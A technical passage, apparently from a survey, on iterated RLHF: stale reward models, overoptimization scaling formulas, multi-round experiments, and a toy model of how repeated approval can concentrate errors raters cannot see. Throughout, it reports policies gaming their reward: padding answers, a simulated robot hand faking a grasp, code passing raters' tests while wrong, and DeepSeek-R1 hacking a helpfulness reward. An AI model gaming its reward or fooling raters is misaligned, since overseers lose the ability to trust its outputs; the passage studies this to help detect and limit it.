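The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first dataset, 70% from the rejection-sampling dataset and 67% from the online dataset. The responses had improved from each dataset to the next, by the reward model's own scores, and two good responses are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. Bai and colleagues took this as a reason for optimism, since the online data covered distinctions that the older data didn't, but it also means that newer labels are harder for the reward model to predict. All three figures measure agreement with raters rather than correctness.

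Raters clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained without online data. But the online policies also had about 20% more preference data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. One policy's reward model was trained on the roughly 44,000 original comparisons. The other's was trained on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original, rejection-sampling and online data. All other settings were identical. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

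This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful than the same number of labels on worse ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly loop, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought rater quality had probably improved, which would favor the later data. More importantly for rater-fooling, the raters' own preferences decided the comparison, so a policy that had learned to fool them would also have won.

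The loop didn't remove all reward-model error either. Bai and colleagues had raters compare snapshots of the final policies and converted the results to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 174-point lead means a 73% chance of winning. The policies improved considerably, but by much less than the reward model's scores had predicted. A large part of the discrepancy arose because the reward model scored single replies to other models' conversations during training, whereas in the raters' test the competing policies had written all the earlier replies. Using the reward model to score the raters' actual conversations closed much of the gap. Counting only which response it preferred, and not by how much, made little further difference. Much of the remaining gap was probably reward-model error that weekly updates hadn't corrected.

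### A formula for several rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much repetition should help under simple assumptions. In their experiments, a 6-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the raters and supplied the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve closely followed

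$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL distance and $R$ is the gain in gold reward. The coefficient $a$ sets how much the policy gains from moving, and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model becomes misleading as the policy moves further. $R$ peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

To extend the formula to $k$ rounds, Gao and colleagues assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ from successive rounds add up. If each round covers a distance of $d/k$, it contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$. Adding up $k$ such rounds gives

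$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

With $a=1$, $b=0.4$, a total distance of 10 and natural logarithms, a single round gives $10\times(1-0.4\times2.303)$, or about 0.79. The policy has gone past the peak of about 1.79, which was at a distance of 4.5. Five rounds of distance 2 each contribute $2\times(1-0.4\times0.693)$, or about 1.45, for a total of about 7.23. The policy ends up equally far from its starting point, but never leaves the range in which the current reward model is useful.

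The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. In this example, ten rounds give 10, which is what the policy would gain if the reward model never became misleading. Twenty rounds give 12.8, which makes no sense because it exceeds that gain. The formula overestimates the gain from very short rounds because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at a distance of zero. Gao and colleagues say that the result must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they left finding that number to later research.

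Both assumptions are also doubtful. The coefficients could improve as labels accumulate, or get worse as responses become harder to rank, as the falling accuracies at Anthropic suggest. Distances add up only if the policy keeps moving in roughly the same direction. The formula also assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. Anthropic restarted every time, so its last policy had to cover the whole distance in one run. Fresh labels help there because the reward model has been trained on responses from further along that path, but the formula doesn't directly predict the size of the gain.

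Repeating the training does not change the $a$ term because that term reflects noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold reward plus random error, and both vary equally from one response to another. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in gold reward, so selecting for high scores partly selects for random error. A new reward model trained on the same number of similar labels has different random errors of about the same size, so the policy loses the same share of its gain again. By contrast, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $b$ term to responses unlike the training data, such as answers much longer than any in that data. New labels on such responses correct this error.

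We are still assuming that $a$ stays constant. A company that keeps all its old labels trains each reward model on more data than the one before, and the extra data should also reduce the noise.

Neither coefficient includes rater error. Gao and colleagues state that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, including cases where a labeler chooses something that only appears right. They give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

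### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated preference training directly. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, stood in for the human raters and supplied the gold reward. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the large model labeled them, and the experimenters trained a new reward model. They then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty, so that overoptimization would have time to develop. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran nearly every configuration eight times with different random seeds.

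A developer who repeats RLHF has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues varied the preference pairs, the reward models and the policy's starting point.

| What carries over | Options compared | Results after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Newest batch only; a sample from all batches, equal in size to one batch; all batches pooled | Pooling did best, mainly at KL distances of 50 to 200 nats; the other two were still much better than one round |
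| Reward models | Newest only; average or lowest score across all of them; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models; with the larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to pooling the data |
| Policy | Restart from the fine-tuned model; continue from the last policy; start from a blend of the last round's initial and final weights | Restarting was the most reliable; continuing failed after early overoptimization; blending improved steadily but didn't catch up |

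When the experimenters pooled the data and restarted the policy, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to below the starting policy's level once the KL distance passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances, however the experimenters combined the data.

Pooling has an advantage because the fourth reward model learns from four batches instead of one. The other two options help separate the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. A reward model trained only on the newest batch is trained on no more labels than the first one was, and it still prevented the collapse, so the source of the labels matters a great deal regardless of their number. Old labels are useful too, because a reward model trained only on recent responses has no direct evidence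 about faults that the policy no longer shows but might return to.

Production teams do the same. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the batches collected so far. From the September 2024 version to the December 2024 version, accuracy on a test set covering the whole period rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chat data and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive chats. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since only the later model had trained on the later batches.

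For most methods, the gains became small after about three rounds. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two rewards and found that they drifted apart at high KL distances in every round, though fastest in the first. This drift did not fully show up in the average scores. Every design still had a small amount of overoptimization after four rounds.

Repeated preference training has no guaranteed end point. Ideally, it would reach a reward model that stays the same when developers optimize a policy against it, collect new labels and retrain. Under a known theorem, the process is guaranteed to move steadily toward such a reward model if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. This condition generally fails with PPO, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. In principle, the process could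 keep replacing one exploitable fault with another.

The failed recoveries are the most worrying result for companies that keep training the same weights. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the last policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long optimization had made its responses so uniform that a better reward model had little to select from. Starting from blended weights helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model improved every round, even though preference data was sampled the same way.

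A company would probably see this less often. Wolf and colleagues deliberately continued each run far past its peak, whereas a production team normally picks an earlier checkpoint. Bai and colleagues report that their KL distance typically stayed below 100 nats, though such figures are hard to compare between models. Small reward models are also easier to exploit than large ones. Still, the experiment shows that a better reward model in the fourth round doesn't necessarily undo damage from the first.

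### Updating every few dozen labels

In 2022 Anthropic updated its models weekly. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested much shorter intervals at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters. The training set had 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, with one simulated choice per prompt. They compared four methods:

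- Offline training collected all labels on the starting policy's responses, then trained one reward model and one policy.
- Periodic training stopped after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, retrained both models from the start on all the labels so far, and used the new policy to write the next responses.
- Continuous training adjusted the existing reward model and policy after every batch of 64.
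- Uncertainty-guided training did the same but also chose which responses to compare. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt and requested a label for the pair whose outcome was hardest to predict, judging by how much 100 small networks disagreed about it.

Performance was the share of comparisons the trained policy won against the starting policy, with the same simulator as judge. All three methods that updated the policy during collection did much better than offline training. The uncertainty-guided method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. It reached that level before the periodic method would have finished collecting its first set of labels. Extrapolating from fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones.

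Fresh labels don't keep training stable on their own. Earlier methods with continuous updates improved for a while and then collapsed. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but also slowed the improvement. The team instead added a small positive number to every reinforcement signal. Normally, the signal is the predicted chance that a response beats its rival, minus one half, so a response with a 45% chance gets −0.05 and becomes less likely. With an addition of, say, 0.02, it gets −0.03. This small bias toward what the policy already writes prevented the collapse.

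The experiment measures how efficiently a policy learns its judge's preferences. With people as judges, a method that needs a tenth of the labels to learn their preferences might also need far fewer to learn their mistakes. Choosing pairs by uncertainty probably wouldn't prevent this. If raters consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the 100 networks' predictions about it will soon agree, and the method will stop selecting those pairs for labeling.

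### When new pairs don't expose the fault

A rater can dislike a fault and still fail to correct it, because a preference label only ranks two responses. For example, in *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that its good responses to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI", while its poor responses didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

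When two responses were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But the word appeared more often in better answers, so the labels still favored it. After one round of PPO, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then repeated the process for five rounds. In each new round they took the best policy so far, had it answer 2,560 new prompts, added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy. In the second and third rounds, the word spread as quickly as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and training largely held it back only in the fifth. The fifth-round policy's answers also improved more slowly.

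The delay occurs because, once nearly every response contains the word "AI", both responses in a new pair contain it, and the label carries no information about it. The new pairs never penalized the word but diluted the old pairs that had favored it, until the reward model barely rewarded or penalized it. The starting model was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and an unwanted habit. But other habits can cause the same problem. If every response opens with flattery, raters who dislike flattery can't express that by choosing between two such responses.

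Production pipelines partly avoid this by comparing responses from different models. Anthropic deployed several snapshots together, and Meta paired different variants of Llama 2. Hahm and colleagues, by contrast, drew all the responses in a round from one policy. If even a minority of pairs compare a new policy with a model that lacks the habit, the habit should show up in the labels much sooner.

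Another approach is to look at many responses together. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces Dynalize, which uses a separate language model to periodically read the policy's responses and their scores during training. This model identifies undesirable behaviors that the reward model seems to reward and writes penalties for them. It could detect that every response contains the same word or compliment. But it can only penalize what it identifies as a fault, so it may also miss a convincing wrong answer.

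A reward model must also be able to represent the correction. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining on a policy's own output can otherwise reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. In the length example, longer responses won 88 of the first 100 comparisons and 20 of the next 100, or 54% overall. A reward model that measures only length will give it little weight when trained on the pooled data. A more capable model can learn that raters wanted complete answers without padding.

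Gauthier and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a simulation whose reward model was a small neural network that kept only the 50 most recent samples. The policy first moved toward the best solution and then drifted away. Giving the reward model more capacity could substantially improve the outcome. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 short iterations, with a reward model in which only the final layer was trainable. Their proposed correction beat standard repeated training in 63% of decided comparisons when it had access to the simulated rater's true preferences, and in 55% when it didn't. All the methods compared were repeated, so the results don't show that repetition did worse than a single round. Production reward models are far larger and keep far more data, so this kind of failure is less likely in production.

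### Which laboratory results a production loop would probably erase

Fresh preference labels are most likely to correct the collapses seen in single-round experiments. When a policy trained against a fixed reward model triples the length of its answers, or ends up with a lower gold reward than it started with, most raters would notice something wrong in the first new batch. Wolf and colleagues found large improvements by the second round with only 1,000 new labels, and companies collect far more. A study that trains once and reports such a collapse therefore overstates how much of it would persist in a product, provided the company compares varied responses and doesn't build on a policy that has already collapsed.

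Even so, the simulated rounds give a best case. Gao, Wolf, Asghari and their colleagues all used the same model to label the responses and to define which ones were good. In the notation $r-t=(r-h)+(h-t)$, they set $h=t$, so the rater error $h-t$ is zero by construction. The labeler could therefore see every fault in those experiments. Real training also produces faults that raters can't see, and we can't learn how common they are from simulated rounds, however many we run.

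New labels alone would probably not have fixed the misleading programs in the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. Many of these programs had passed the raters' own tests, so a second round of labels would have marked them as preferred. Running each problem's full set of unit tests would have exposed them, but that better check would have worked in the first round too.

Other faults depend on what a company asks of its raters. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and the raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Any rater could have caught this by clicking the links, but as long as few did, each weekly batch would have again trained the reward model to score responses with links higher, whether or not the links worked.

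## What happens when a reward model is used after the policy has changed

Most research groups can't afford weekly batches of human labels, so many use an existing reward model to score the new responses in each round. They often call this online training too, although no person judges the new responses. The reward model becomes stale, meaning that it was trained on an earlier policy's responses but now scores those of a later one.

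### Three practices called online training

Under the strict definition in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every iteration adds new preference labels on the current policy's responses and refits the reward model. *RLHF Workflow* also collects new responses in every round, but it picks the better ones with a reward model that was trained once on public preference data and never updated. Other projects, such as Rufus-Air, optimize their own policy against a reward model that another group published.

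| Practice | What is new | What it can correct | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters label new responses | Responses and judgments | Faults that raters notice | Wrong answers that raters approve |
| A frozen reward model labels new responses | Responses only | Faults that already get low scores | All of the reward model's errors, including any that match the raters' |
| An old reward model scores a different policy | The policy | Faults that already get low scores, if the scores still make sense for unfamiliar responses | The same errors, plus new ones on kinds of response missing from its training data |

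A frozen reward model can still improve the policy by giving low scores to faults such as rudeness, which the next round of training will then discourage. But if it gives high scores to needlessly long answers to simple questions, every round will encourage them again.

The first two practices can look identical in code because simulations of the first, such as the one by Wolf and colleagues, also use a model as the labeler. Those simulations treat the model's labels as the truth, but in *RLHF Workflow* the labeling model only approximates human raters, so its mistakes are reward-model error.

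How to treat uncertainty also depends on whether new labels will arrive. When the method in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* refits the reward model, it adds an optimism term that, among reward models that explain the labels about equally well, favors one that predicts a higher best score. The policy then tries responses that might be good, and the next labels show whether they were. With a frozen reward model, no new labels would test those guesses, so caution makes more sense. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that penalize responses whose estimated reward is less trustworthy.

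### Several rounds against a frozen reward model

*RLHF Workflow* trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for three rounds, using 20,000 prompts per round and a reward model of the same size. The policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. Each round then used DPO to train the policy on all the pairs collected so far. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a reference model's, the final policy won 31.3% of comparisons, against 22.5% for a policy trained by DPO on a fixed dataset. Both figures are length-controlled, meaning that they correct for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

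New responses help even without new human labels. The paper conjectures that reward models usually generalize better than policies. A reward model may give a high score to a good response that the policy rarely writes, and training on that score makes responses like it more common.

The policy also picked up the reward model's biases. Across responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with length, but training made the policy's responses much longer. With a different reward model, whose correlation was 0.19, responses were another 14% longer and the length-controlled win rate was 20.7%. That reward model was also worse at judging reasoning, so length isn't the whole explanation. Subtracting 0.001 points per character from the original reward made responses 42% shorter and raised the length-controlled win rate to 38.1%. On a second benchmark,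 which doesn't correct for length, the same change lowered the win rate from 29.1% to 22.1%.

A short derivation shows why repetition can amplify such a bias. The KL-penalized objective described earlier has an exact solution, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the next round keeps the same reward but measures KL distance from the new policy. It multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ rounds

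$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this idealized case, a single round with a penalty weight of $\beta/k$ would produce exactly the same policy as $k$ rounds with weight $\beta$ against a frozen reward model. Suppose padded and plain answers are equally common at first, the reward model scores padded ones 0.1 points higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The share of padded answers is then 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. One round with a third of the penalty would also produce 95%.

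Keeping the original policy as the reference would hold the share at 73% no matter how many rounds followed. *RLHF Workflow* kept its original reference but still reports that repetition amplified the length bias. Actual training only approximates the exact solution, and always labeling the higher-scoring response as the winner exaggerates small differences in score.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds against a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model, resetting the reference model in each round. By the third round, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were on average almost three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Its raw win rate was 57.6%, up from 30.4% after one round of DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. The three-round policy scored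 lower than the one-round policy on two other benchmarks, with 18.1% against 22.1% on one and 6.41 against 6.50 out of 10 on the other.

A length penalty kept the answers about as long as GPT-4's and raised the length-controlled win rate to 50.5%. The penalty needed no new labels because a program can measure length. But someone first had to notice the problem, and no formula this simple can detect a false claim about grapefruit juice.

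In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid freezing the judge by having a 70-billion-parameter policy grade its own responses. Training the policy therefore also changed the judge, but without adding new human labels. Across three versions, the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose over the same period, from 78.7% to 81.7%. In blind comparisons of answers to 50 prompts, the researchers also favored the later versions more strongly.

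Longer answers are therefore not always a sign of exploitation. Some of the added length may have made the answers more complete, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of the measured improvement. To tell exploitation from real improvement, someone would have to check whether the extra text was correct and useful, because the length-controlled score only adjusts for a judge's preference for longer answers.

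### How quickly a production reward model lost accuracy

The best public measurement of the accuracy loss that Meta noted with Llama 2 in 2023 comes from the company's social chat characters. Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of preference pairs collected between September and December 2024. They trained each reward model on all the batches up to its date. The first number in each cell below is accuracy on static chats, where annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation. The second is accuracy on interactive chats, where annotators talked to the character themselves and judged each reply.

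| Reward model trained on data through | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October 18 | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November 18 | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December 29 | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

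The first row shows how one reward model's accuracy changes as the product changes. On static chats, the September model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch and 56 to 58% of the time on the next three. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%. Each column compares different reward models on the same pairs. On the December batch, for example, accuracy on static chats rose from 61.9% to 74.2% once a model had trained on December labels.

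An accuracy of 50% means that the scores carry no information about which response annotators preferred, because tossing a coin would do as well. Accuracies slightly above 50% are also weaker than they look. If the reward model is equally likely to be wrong whichever response won, its verdict gives

$$I(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about the annotator's choice, where $p$ is its accuracy. That comes to 0.15 bits at 72.5%, 0.015 bits at 57.2% and zero at 50%. By this measure, the September model lost about nine-tenths of its information on static chats within one batch.

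A reward model with no information about annotators' preferences still affects the policy. It scores some responses higher than others, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The policy may change as much as before, but in directions unrelated to those preferences.

Most of the drop in accuracy appeared immediately, between batches less than four weeks apart, and the September model then got little worse through December. This suggests that each batch reflected a somewhat different set of preferences. Nie and colleagues draw a similar conclusion because later training data barely improved accuracy on earlier batches. The later data also did little harm to earlier results, which is a further reason to keep old labels when adding new ones.

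Harder comparisons can't explain the whole decline, because the newer reward models predicted the later batches well after training on them. But besides changing the policy, Meta added image generation during this period. Its annotators' questions also changed, and each batch drew on new conversations with users. Pairs within a batch may also share characters or annotators, which would make a reward model look better on its own batch. The table therefore measures how reward models' accuracy declines as the product changes, and changes in the policy account for an unknown part of that decline.

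Noise in the labels also lowers some of the figures. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. They trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair and compared it with a baseline that had no such training. Training raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% on pairs labeled by a single annotator, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

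If a random share $\epsilon$ of the labels is flipped, a true accuracy of $p$ appears as

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2\epsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If a fifth of the labels were flipped, a reward model that is 70% accurate would measure as 62% accurate. Label noise therefore pulls measured accuracy toward 50%, but a useful reward model would measure at 50% only if the labels were no better than coin tosses. The interactive labels were better than that, since reward models trained on them reached 61 to 67% accuracy.

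### Old prompts also matter

Meta also ran a test on live users that compared two copies of the same model, one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. It scored only 1.6% higher on engagement breadth, the share of the test period in which users engaged.

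In a chat product, a prompt includes the conversation so far, including replies written by an earlier model. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer earn a higher reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps, which they attribute to the policy imitating earlier turns. Correcting the reward model therefore may not remove a behavior that the policy can still copy from old conversations.

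Laboratory studies usually draw their prompts from a fixed public dataset, so they can't detect the effect of fresh prompts. The Meta test shows that fresh prompts help a policy reach its training goal, which could increase or reduce how much the policy fools raters. The test measures how much people used the product, and a more engaging reply may be less accurate.

### Using one policy's reward model for another

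A reward model published by another group may be stale from the first step. Liu and colleagues, for example, used one that another project had trained on GPT-4's rankings of other models' answers. The Meta measurements probably make such reuse look better than it is, because all four batches came from the same product and annotators followed much the same guidelines. A borrowed reward model may be used on different prompts and under a different standard for what makes a good answer.

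Some developers build the reward model from the policy itself. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek started its reward model from fine-tuned checkpoints of the model it was training. This makes the policy less likely to contain factual knowledge that the reward model lacks. But reinforcement learning then changes the policy, so starting this way doesn't keep the reward model up to date. DeepSeek also included the reasoning behind each reward in the preference data to reduce reward hacking on specific tasks.

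The company's next major report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the same problem. The model hacked the reward model for helpfulness, and its performance on complex reasoning tasks got worse. DeepSeek could detect this because many reasoning tasks have answers that a program can check. If the same training had made the model's medical advice less accurate but more appealing, those tests might not have detected it.

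*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that developers watch for responses with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, and that they test policies with something other than the reward model used in training. Most studies of frozen reward models use a separate judge, but it is usually another language model, which may share the reward model's bias toward long or confident answers.

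### Updating the reward model during a run

Even a company that collects labels every week usually keeps its reward model fixed while it optimizes the policy, so the reward model can become stale within a single run. Several recent methods therefore update it during the run. Asghari and colleagues did this with new simulated labels, and others have tried it without new preference labels.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use the reward model's own scores as the source of new training examples. They first train the reward model on preference pairs in the usual way. They then add a second output, the anchor, which predicts the average score that the policy's responses to a prompt will receive. Each training step then works as follows:

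1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The method subtracts the anchor from each score. Suppose the anchor is 3 and four responses score 4.5, 3.2, 2.9 and 1.0. Their differences are +1.5, +0.2, −0.1 and −2.0.
3. It drops responses whose scores are too close to the anchor. Early in training, this might leave only the responses that scored 4.5 and 1.0. The threshold falls as training continues, so closer cases count later.
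4. It updates the reward model to push the remaining high scores further above the anchor and the remaining low scores further below it. It skips prompts that have responses on only one side.
5. It adjusts the anchor to the group's average score, scores the responses again with the updated reward model, and uses the new scores to train the policy.

Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Training policies with the improved reward model also raised their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%. These gains are modest but consistent, and they required no annotation. The method may work because the reward model's most confident scores are usually right, so training on them makes its other scores more consistent.

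But the method has no outside source of correction. If the response that scored 4.5 was the padded one, the update in step 4 would raise its score further, whereas a rater might have marked it down. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing the policy produces difficult examples for the current reward model. Those examples are useful only if they are labeled correctly, and here the labels come from the reward model itself. The benchmarks also consist of fixed test pairs, so they don't directly measure whether the policy found fewer faults to exploit.

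*Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model in the same training step, and gives the reward model a reference answer alongside the question and the response. For the grapefruit question, a reference answer of "no" would let the reward model give a fluent "yes" a lower score, even if most raters would have approved of it. The method works only where a reliable reference answer exists, which excludes many of the open-ended requests that companies use preference training for.

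### How reuse biases a laboratory estimate

Like single-round studies, experiments with a frozen reward model overstate visible exploits, such as excessive length and repetition, compared with a product whose developers collect fresh labels. These experiments are more realistic for pipelines like Nemotron-4's and Rufus-Air's, which repeated or ran optimization without new human labels. Even with fresh labels, one long run can optimize too much against the reward model, as happened with Meta's failed version 12.

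The bias can go the other way for rater-fooling. By October, the September reward model's scores barely predicted which replies annotators preferred in interactive chats. A policy optimized against those scores couldn't reliably learn to please annotators, whether its replies were good or bad. A fresh reward model better predicts their approval, including approval they give by mistake. A laboratory run with a stale reward model may therefore produce a lot of strange text that doesn't fool raters, and understate how much a policy would learn to mislead them with an up-to-date one.

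The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is an exception, because the policy learned to fool people even though the reward never changed. The reward reproduced the raters' lasting reliance on a few easy tests, so it could keep matching their mistakes as the policy changed.

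## Errors that human raters cannot see and how repeated selection favors them

Even a pipeline with weekly labels, varied comparisons and an up-to-date reward model leaves rater error in place.

The worry is that, after enough rounds, most of the faults left in such a pipeline's outputs will be ones that raters miss. New labels correct only the faults that raters notice, and optimization makes approved outputs more common, whether or not they are correct. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this selection argument to AI agents that do safety research. They argue, without experimental evidence, that training for human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

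Hidden errors may make up a larger share of all errors only because repeated selection has removed the visible ones, which would be an improvement. For hidden errors to become steadily more common among all outputs, raters must also prefer them to correct answers, and that preference needs separate evidence.

### What raters notice

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The system periodically showed a person two video clips of an agent's behavior, asked which came closer to the goal, and updated its reward model as training continued, so the labels were fresh throughout. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera angle would probably have kept rewarding this. The researchers fixed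 the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

Gao and colleagues cite this case in section 4.5 of their paper, where they say the main limitation of their work is that it omits rater error.

Raters also miss errors in text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people tended to trust language models' answers when they were fluent and well structured. Evaluators skimmed, matched keywords and filled gaps in the reasoning themselves, and they had difficulty detecting contradictions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, with online research allowed. Their verdicts matched those of high-quality raters 75.1% of the time.

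However, training can reduce an error even if raters often miss it. Suppose they approve 90% of correct answers and 80% of answers with a certain error. Training should slowly reduce the error because raters still approve it less often than the truth. Training can also reduce a hidden fault that tends to occur with a visible one. If invented quotations mostly occur in clumsy answers, raters who dislike clumsy answers will reduce both. The argument therefore requires that raters approve answers with the error at least as often as correct answers, not just that they often miss it.

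### A toy model of repeated approval

A small calculation shows how much depends on that comparison. Suppose that each round keeps only the outputs that raters approve and trains the policy to reproduce them in the same proportions. If output type $i$ has share $p_i$ and approval rate $a_i$, its share in the next round is

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,a_i}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

In a hypothetical example, a policy's outputs are initially 70% correct, 20% visibly wrong and 10% wrong in a way raters cannot see. Raters approve 90% of the correct outputs, 10% of the visibly wrong ones and 90% of those with hidden errors.

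| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.0% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| Visibly wrong | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Wrong in a hidden way | 10.0% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| All errors | 30.0% | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| False positive rate | 36.7% | 75.5% | 88.1% |
| Wrong and approved, out of all outputs | 11.0% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Total errors fall from 30% to about 13%, while the false positive rate rises from about 37% to 88%. The policy hasn't learned any new way to fool people, since there is still one hidden error for every seven correct answers. Raters accept about 11 wrong outputs in 100 throughout (last row). A rising false positive rate can therefore just mean that training has removed the errors that are easy to spot.

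If raters instead approve 95% of hidden errors, perhaps because wrong answers can sound more certain than correct ones, each round multiplies the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers by 0.95/0.90, an increase of 5.6%. Over 20 rounds the ratio nearly triples. The total error rate falls from 30% to 15.4% after one round and 14.0% after two, but then rises to 15.8% after five rounds, 19.7% after ten and 29.6% after twenty. By then the policy is wrong about as often as at the start, but nearly all its errors are hidden, and raters' overall approval has risen from 74.5% to 91.5%.

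A study that stopped after two rounds would find that training had halved the error rate, and it would have trouble detecting the rise in hidden errors among outputs that aren't visibly wrong. The first round raises the share of those outputs with hidden errors from 12.5% to 13.1%. Detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 48,000 checked outputs from each policy. After 20 rounds, about 85 would be enough. For comparison, Wen and colleagues had raters judge outputs on 250 questions per dataset.

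If raters instead approve 85% of hidden errors, the odds shrink by 5.6% per round and fall to about a third of their original value after 20 rounds. A difference of five percentage points in either direction determines whether repetition spreads the error or removes it.

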